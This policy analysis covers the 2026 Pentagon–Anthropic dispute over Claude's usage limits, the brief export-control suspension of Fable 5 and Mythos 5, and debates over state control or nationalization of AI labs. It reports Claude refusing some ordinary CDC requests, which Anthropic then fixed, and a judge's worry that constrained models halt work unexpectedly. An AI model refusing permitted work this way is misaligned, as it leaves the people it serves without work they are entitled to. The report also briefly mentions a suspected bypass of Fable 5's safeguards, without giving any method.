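The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the military. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports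 that the majority found the decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

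The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. The 2010 law defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives from largely the same events.

Lin's order is more convincing about sabotage, because the government produced no evidence that Anthropic had planned any or could interfere with a model already in use. Katsas's worry is more realistic, since a model can refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix. However, every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so unexpected refusals are a weak reason to exclude one lab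 instead of testing every lab's models.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. Under the rulings so far, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. It cannot stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic, and the president cannot enforce the ban on the rest of the government.

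### What the other labs accepted

At the February meeting Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said it opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It tried to reconcile these positions by writing existing laws and Pentagon policies into the contract. The models would also run in the cloud, behind OpenAI's safety software. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. It has said that later changes in law or policy would not loosen these limits, but the limits are only as strict as the rules were in early 2026. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, for example, requires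 "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not ban such weapons.

In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He ran a rival company that had just lost its place at the Pentagon, and his criticism is partly unfair. Safety software can block a request even if an official ignores the contract, which Anthropic's written limits could not do. It could also block a legitimate request at a bad moment, which is the danger Katsas described. The Pentagon was willing to accept such software from OpenAI, which suggests that officials minded Anthropic's claim to a veto, or its public criticism, more than the technical risk.

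xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems in February. Press reports in April described a similar agreement with Google. It stated that Google's models were not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but it gave the company no veto over lawful operations. None of these contracts is public in full, so outsiders cannot compare them clause by clause.

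In their Bloomberg Government article, Eldar and Ørberg trace the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI to their legal forms. OpenAI's foundation can spend its share of the profits on charity, so its directors can defend a Pentagon contract as a way to pay for medical research. Anthropic's mission is to build AI safely, and its board has no such argument. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two companies and one episode. The founders' personal views may explain as much, since they hold half the votes. Employees also do not always agree with their company's choice. A group of OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

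### The Fable 5 restriction

The second dispute was shorter. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organizations because it is so good at hacking. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order required it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

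Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying with the order. The government had not ordered it to shut them down for Americans, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic presumably could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in an evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they now need a way to check users' nationality.

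Anthropic did not name the agency or the legal provision behind the order. The agency was almost certainly the Commerce Department, which runs most export controls on commercial technology and later lifted this one. Export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's employees. The department can also impose a license requirement by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia over AI chips in 2022. It may have used that power here, but the exact provision remains unclear.

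Officials were apparently worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Cairo Review mentions reports that Amazon had alerted the officials. Amazon was a large shareholder in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a false alarm.

The government published no evidence, but there was a clear case for acting quickly. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. If only the safeguards separated the public model from the restricted one, a report that those safeguards had failed was serious. Waiting weeks for a full technical study could have left foreign hackers with access to the model.

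Anthropic replied that outside testers and government experts had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release. It said it had seen only a narrow weakness, which produced minor results that users could already get from other companies' models. It argued that no lab could release anything if officials applied the same standard to everyone. It also complained that the government had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic did not dispute that the state should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law.

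The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). That does not settle who was right, because officials may have overreacted or Anthropic may have fixed a real problem during those 18 days.

Ten days after Trump signed the June order on frontier models, officials used the government's existing powers over exports to take a released model away from its users. The order had left those powers in place, so the word "voluntary" in it gives a lab little protection.

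### Contract, exclusion and regulation

The government used several means of control in the two disputes, and they worked very differently.

| Means | What officials wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Claude for all lawful uses | Anthropic refused |
| Threats of exclusion and compulsion | The same | Anthropic refused again |
| Exclusion | Claude out of federal systems, and contractors to cut ties with Anthropic | The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. Lin blocked the wider measures |
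| Export order | No foreign access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Anthropic complied the same day |

A contract needs two signatures, so the Pentagon could not get its clause unless Anthropic agreed. Exclusion punished the refusal without reversing it.

The punishment could have seriously hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the punishment, if applied in full, could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had a stake in the case when it made these forecasts, and its revenue in fact kept growing quickly.

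Government lawyers cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that it had suffered no harm. Lin gave the argument little weight, because the temporary order had protected the company since late March. Anthropic survived a month of the full measures and several months of a much weaker version. Nobody knows how it would have done if Amazon and Google had been forced to choose.

Anthropic could not have escaped the export order by giving up its government customers, and a willful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. It could have challenged the order in court, but its models would probably have stayed offline while it waited for a ruling. It chose to comply and argue its case to officials.

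Judge Lin distinguished the government's "contractual power" as a customer, which lets it stop buying from a company, from its "sovereign power", which lets it forbid others to do business with the company and which the Constitution limits more tightly. The distinction is useful for publicness theory. In Perry and Rainey's typology, the first power would count as market control and the second as polyarchy. Hegseth moved from the first to the second in a single week, so a classification based on the contract alone would have been out of date almost immediately.

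### What the government's reliance on Claude was worth

The government needed Anthropic more than its public statements suggested. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. He would not have needed to make that threat if the Pentagon could have replaced Claude the next day.

In April Anthropic announced that it would offer its new Mythos model to selected organizations for cyber defense. It briefed officials at several agencies, and on April 17 Amodei met senior White House staff to discuss working together. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA and NASA began using the model around then, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. About six weeks earlier, Hegseth had formally found that Anthropic was a risk to national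 security.

This reliance gave Anthropic some bargaining power. Officials kept negotiating after they had announced a final break, and the White House reopened talks within two months. But Anthropic did not get the two limits into a new Pentagon contract. OpenAI's models were a good enough substitute for most military work, and OpenAI was willing to sign. Anthropic had more influence over Mythos, because for a while no other lab offered agencies anything quite like it. A lab's power over the government therefore seems to depend on its lead over its rivals, which can change within months.

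Even Mythos did not protect Anthropic from the export order in June. The Cairo Review suggests that reliance can work against a lab because, if a model becomes central to military operations, the state will want guaranteed access to it and the right to override its developer. Similarly, a city that cannot do without electricity has a strong reason to regulate its power company.

The dispute also illustrates Kettl's point about the smart buyer. Michael's memo rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the Pentagon's own copies of Claude worked. An agency with enough technical staff could have corrected that misunderstanding before the secretary signed anything.

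### Control without much government revenue

The Fable 5 case shows that the state can gain control over a lab by means other than buying from it, although people often assume otherwise. The Pentagon's award was tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue, yet all of the company's customers lost access to its best models because of an official's letter. The government paid nothing for this control and could not have lost it by canceling a contract.

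The Pentagon dispute is less straightforward. Federal spending on Claude probably fell, at least for a time, while government pressure on Anthropic increased. But the pressure did not give the Pentagon more say over Claude. By excluding the model, officials gave up most of their chance to influence how Anthropic adapts it for military use.

Anthropic's small government sales also made the refusal possible, since nearly all of its income came from elsewhere. The Martin Company, with almost no customers besides the government, could not have turned down a clause that the Air Force insisted on. Independence from government money therefore protected Anthropic from the state as a customer, but hardly protected it from the state as a regulator.

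### Political control at each lab

Both disputes involved Anthropic, which had openly criticized the administration's views on AI. Officials might treat a friendlier company more gently, or might never need to press it, so the readings for the other three labs are less certain.

Political control over the release of Anthropic's models is high, since officials withdrew two of them in one evening. Political control over its terms of use is much lower. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's clause and kept its limits, though it lost its Pentagon business as a result.

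The government probably has about as much control over OpenAI's releases as over Anthropic's, because the same export law applies and the government has reportedly restricted GPT-5.6 as well. OpenAI conceded more than Anthropic on military use, accepting the Pentagon's general clause and negotiating exceptions within it. OpenAI has not openly refused a demand, so nobody knows what would happen if an official wanted something those exceptions forbid.

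**Google DeepMind.** The lab has not faced a comparable public dispute. An order like the one on Fable 5 could hurt it more than Anthropic, since it would lock many of its London researchers out of their own model. But Alphabet could easily afford a long lawsuit, and the government uses so many of its other products that a complete break would hurt both sides.

**xAI** is the hardest lab to classify. It reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms without resisting, which could mean that officials control it or that Musk agrees with them. Musk's quarrel with Trump in June 2025 does not help much to settle which, because it concerned rockets and personal politics. The government has not yet publicly told xAI to do anything with Grok that Musk did not want.

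## Forecasts, comparisons and proposals: how much further state direction could go

In June 2026, a government letter led Anthropic to take two models offline in one evening. Yet the government owns no known share of any of the four labs and pays for little of their work. Forecasters disagree about whether government control will keep growing this way, and campaigners disagree about whether the state should own the labs outright. Most of what they write is argument, so it helps to ask what would prove each of them wrong.

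### An early forecast

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that Washington would merge the leading labs into something like the Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, thought this unlikely. Several labs belonged to some of the world's largest companies, so a takeover would be very expensive and lead to years of lawsuits. It might also cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

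Cheng and Katzke expected officials to get what they wanted by other means. They listed thirteen groups of measures, from inspections and limits on customers to government seats on a lab's board, and predicted that officials would use stronger ones as they grew more worried about national security. In reply to a reader, they wrote that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wanted only certain kinds of control.

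Officials have since used or sought several measures on the list. The government barred foreigners from Fable 5, and the June 2026 order set up voluntary early access to new models. The NSA reportedly sought restrictions on sensitive cryptography research.

The forecast was less accurate about how control would develop. Cheng and Katzke expected it to increase progressively, but President Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements in January 2025. Their list also omits the measures the Pentagon took against Anthropic when it stopped buying from the company and pressed others to drop it. They had assumed that a worried government would strengthen its ties to the labs.

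A forecast that lists this many measures is hard to prove wrong, because the list includes ordinary government contracts and some of the measures were bound to happen. Cheng and Katzke conceded that "soft nationalization" is a poor name for the milder ones. A sudden federal takeover of a leading lab would still count against the forecast, as would several years in which officials became more alarmed about AI without gaining more control over the labs.

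### Three stages before a takeover

The Cairo Review arranged similar measures in a sequence in mid-2026. The table translates its stages into the three dimensions of publicness theory.

| Stage | Ownership | Funding | Political control | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility: mandatory reports on models, computing clusters and incidents | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises a little, because officials learn more but cannot yet block anything | Partly reached, mostly through voluntary testing |
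| Conditional permission: a government say over training, release and users | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises sharply, because officials can stop a release | Reached in single cases, such as Fable 5 |
| Operational integration: secret development work, reliance on defense contracts, priority for chips and power | Unchanged | Rises | Rises further, because officials influence what the lab builds | Begun, but contracts are still a tiny part of revenue |
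| Hard nationalization, after a crisis or the failure of earlier stages | Public | Mostly public | Very high | Not reached |

The Cairo Review names four things that could push Washington toward the later stages: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that regulators hear about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. It predicts that the labs will end up resembling weapons makers, with private owners, security clearances and a duty to put the government first in a crisis.

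The stages have not come in order. Claude was in classified use about a year and a half before the government restricted the release of any Anthropic model, and the first stage's reporting requirements are no longer in force. The sequence is more useful as a list of things a government might do than as a timetable.

The Cairo Review predicted that confusion over who could restrict Fable 5 would lead to a more formal review process with clearer authority. The testing framework that officials finalized in August supports the prediction of a more formal process, but because they kept it secret, it doesn't support the prediction of clearer authority.

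The larger forecast would be wrong if the government took over a lab without a crisis, or if Congress or the courts removed these powers and the labs went back to releasing models as they pleased.

### State steering in China

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing has little need to nationalize its AI labs, though American commentators often assume it could do so overnight. Officials can already influence private companies through what the Review calls "state steering". They can require a lab to register its models, direct computing power toward favored projects, and have state-owned companies form partnerships with the lab.

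Press reports from 2026 fit the description. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that China's planning agency had told the labs Moonshot and StepFun to get government approval before accepting American investment. The next month, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that some staff at companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad. Cheng and Katzke had also imagined travel limits, but imposed by the US government. In July, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting that access.

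These reports rely on anonymous sources, but in October two ministries publicly proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would have to register before exporting any of them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft exempts access through programming interfaces, so foreign customers could still use a model running in China. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to release open models and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

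The labs' owners are still mostly private. WireScreen (2026), which traces the ownership of Chinese companies, reports that DeepSeek's founder controls 81.6 percent of the company. Moonshot's founder holds 51.8 percent of its Beijing company. MiniMax's founder owns less than a quarter of its shares but controls it through extra voting rights, much as Musk controls SpaceX.

Public money is less visible and seems to be increasing. WireScreen traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies. DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time in June, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Some had expected a state chip fund to lead that round. By November, the investors in DeepSeek's next round included the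 state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Chen (2026) describes the wider pattern of state investment in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*.

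In Perry and Rainey's scheme, DeepSeek is probably a regulated enterprise, with private owners and mainly private funding but under political control. Moonshot is closer to the border between private and public, although its founder still has a majority.

The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) suggests that the Chinese state is powerful but often changes course. It divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. The government invested heavily and regulated little until early 2020, then reasserted control over technology companies, then loosened its restrictions from late 2022 to help the economy. In the fourth period, which began with DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, confidence in Chinese technology was rising while the economy was weak. Technological confidence and economic strength had previously risen and fallen together, so Carnegie found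 it hard to predict what Beijing would do next. The reports from 2026 suggest that Beijing has been tightening control, but it has loosened control before and could do so again.

Strong political control does not necessarily mean military work. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved with the Chinese military, while Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. Judged by defense work alone, Anthropic might seem more public than DeepSeek, although outsiders would have difficulty finding Chinese military contracts.

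According to the Cairo Review, Beijing holds back from takeovers because its labs need talented people who are free to experiment, and bureaucrats might drive them away. This explanation would look wrong if the state took over a successful lab that was already cooperating and the lab stayed at the frontier. The claim that Beijing steers its labs would be in doubt if a Chinese lab publicly refused an official demand, as Anthropic did, and carried on much as before.

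### Should the state own the labs?

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the US government take over the two companies, but only if investors give up on them. They argue that investors could easily do so, because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, while free models are only slightly behind. If the companies collapse, they want Congress to turn the companies' research teams into something like national laboratories. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centers, as many already do with water and electricity.

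This plan would change all three dimensions. The state would own the labs, taxpayers and users would fund them, and Congress would oversee them. Schneier and Sanders think models could then serve the public instead of advertisers and shareholders.

Investors were still willing to back the labs in late November, as Anthropic's listing showed. If the labs become reliably profitable, the proposal, by its own terms, no longer applies.

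The plan's treatment of staff is harder to defend. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let unhappy researchers leave. The Bell Report attributed the government's loss of good scientists partly to its pay, and most of the Energy Department's national laboratories avoid the civil service scale by using contractors' staff. A public AI lab on civil service salaries would give up one of the main advantages of the institutions it was supposed to copy.

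Some writers would nationalize at least part of the AI industry without waiting for a crash. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and does not want oligarchs to control it. In Singapore, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett proposed nationalizing parts of the industry because AI may be a public good. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replied that the state would do better as a referee, setting rules and providing places to test new tools. The state could do this without owning shares, so Khanna's proposal would affect only political authority, one of the three dimensions of publicness.

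Adam Thierer objects to public ownership in any form. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he argues that people find out which ideas work through competition. He warns that officials with a stake in AI companies would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer would deal with AI's dangers and profits through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. That would keep all three dimensions low, or at least raise political control about equally for every firm.

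Thierer calls equity stakes "soft" nationalization, while Cheng and Katzke use the term mainly for control without a change of owner. Either can easily occur without the other. A small non-voting stake would count as soft nationalization for Thierer even if officials never gave the lab an instruction. The Fable 5 order, which came four days after Thierer's article, was the kind of interference Thierer fears, but it falls outside Thierer's definition because it involved no shares or profit-sharing.

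The argument about competition is strongest against a single state-owned lab and weaker against a government that is only a passive shareholder. The US government could in principle hold shares this way, as Norway's oil fund does in Alphabet.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that governments receive small stakes, with few or no voting rights, in the AI companies they help with computing power, contracts or energy. A separate public fund would hold the shares, so that the ministry regulating a lab did not also profit from it. Companies would get no protection from antitrust law and no promise of a rescue. In return for public help, they might also have to offer cheap computing time to universities or pay to retrain workers.

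Kalash's plan would change ownership slightly and political control hardly at all. It would give citizens little money at first, since the 5 percent of OpenAI under discussion in 2026 was worth only about $125 per American. Kalash expects the main benefit to be legitimacy, because people may accept a powerful company more readily if they share in its success.

Kalash also identifies the main danger, that a government might go easy on a company it partly owns. If regulators became noticeably gentler with a lab after the state bought shares, the firewalls would have failed. Voters might also want more than a passive stake. Someone who thinks a lab is about to release a dangerous model will want a veto, but Kalash's fund is designed not to have one.

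Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposes that several governments share both costs and control. The United States, its allies and private companies would jointly train the most advanced models at secure sites, and access to scarce chips would be the incentive to join. This would greatly increase public funding and political control. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal assumes better models will keep requiring much more computing power, so that only a few visible and very expensive projects can compete. If someone found a cheap way to train a frontier model, governments would have far less control over who built one.

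### The gradient of publicness

Most of these writers want to change how much the state owns, pays for or decides. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) use "public" differently in *Public AI*, a white paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They grade AI projects on three characteristics. "Public attributes" means that people can freely use and inspect the project. "Public functions" means that it serves goals such as education or research. "Public control" means that the public funds, produces or oversees it, though the state doesn't have to own it.

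Sieker and colleagues combine these into a "gradient of publicness" with six levels.

| Level | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open components from companies | PyTorch, software that Meta released | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2. Commercial infrastructure with a public purpose | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | High | Moderate | Low |
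| 3. Public computing infrastructure | The EU's AI Factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 4. Public components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5. Complete public systems on commercial computers | OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI | High | Moderate to high | Low over computing |
| 6. Complete public systems | Alia, a Spanish language model from a public research center | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

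The leading closed models from the four American labs don't reach even the first level. Secret work for the NSA would move a lab to the right on Bozeman's grid without raising it on this gradient. OLMo, from a private nonprofit, ranks near the top although no government directs it. DeepSeek has published the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how they behave, but Sieker and colleagues give it only limited credit because it has not been open about its training data.

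The gradient is closer to Moulton's realized publicness than to Bozeman's grid, because it partly measures what the public gets. It suits a ministry deciding which projects to fund. But it has the same weakness as the old single line from public to private, so the three columns are more informative than the level. Public control is lower at level 5 than at level 4, which means a project can rise on the gradient while the public loses control over part of it.

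Sieker and colleagues recommend keeping at least one fully open model near the frontier, along with public computing power and better support for open software. These policies would raise public funding without necessarily giving officials more control over the four labs. They are based on the belief that open systems with a public purpose will serve the public better. If schools and hospitals ignored such models, or criminals benefited most from them, a high place on the gradient would be a poor guide to public benefit.

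### What limits the state

A government cannot order people to have good ideas, however much power it has over their lab. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab, imagines officials forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its objections to military tasks. The company obeys, but people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. A few senior researchers leave, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors become nervous, the government guarantees the lab's debts in exchange for board seats, and officials end up controlling a company that no longer makes the best models.

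Events so far support only part of this story. A public fight with the president did not deter Anthropic's investors, who put record sums into the company within the year. But the courts blocked most of the wider penalties, and no official has yet taken the most important step, forcing a lab to retrain a model.

The researchers' bargaining power may not last. According to jhallard, a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but the labs are trying to automate much of that work. If 15 executives could run a lab with mostly automated research, the government could pressure them as it has long pressured defense contractors. Until then, the state has to rely on the researchers' expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* points out that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so officials may not know what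 to demand.

Business customers limit how far the state can direct a lab, because they can choose another supplier if politics makes the lab unreliable or its models worse. A lab that depends on their revenue therefore has a strong reason to resist changes that suit only the government. This limit would weaken if the government became a dominant customer, because labs would then compete to please officials. It is also weaker when officials treat every lab alike, since customers would have fewer alternatives.

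Foreign customers have another reason to leave. The Cairo Review argues that whenever Washington interferes with American models, Chinese open models become more attractive, because nobody can switch off a copy that a company runs on its own computers. A government that wants other countries to depend on its labs cannot cut them off very often. Beijing has a similar problem, which may be why its draft export rules exempt access through programming interfaces.

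Shareholders have legal protection against an outright takeover. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because no law authorized it. Even if Congress passed such a law, the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation for the property it took. Compensation for OpenAI alone would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

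Regulation is different, because the government usually owes nothing when a rule only makes a business less profitable. Courts consider how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the kind of action the government took. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an anonymous essay, suggests that licensing or limits on compute could lead to successful claims for compensation if they destroyed a lab's business. A short restriction like the one on Fable 5 probably would not. Shareholders' rights are therefore a much stronger barrier to public ownership than to political control. They would also be a weak barrier to Schneier and Sanders's plan, since shares in a bankrupt lab might be worth very little.

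Whoever owns the labs has to pay for compute. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research budget at $200 billion a year. Anthropic's commitments alone total roughly four times that, although they are spread over many years. A state-owned lab could cancel some commitments or train fewer models, as Schneier and Sanders recommend, but it might then fall behind companies that kept spending.

The government can direct the labs cheaply today because private investors and customers pay for the chips and data centers. If its demands drove those investors away, the government would have to replace their money or accept weaker labs.
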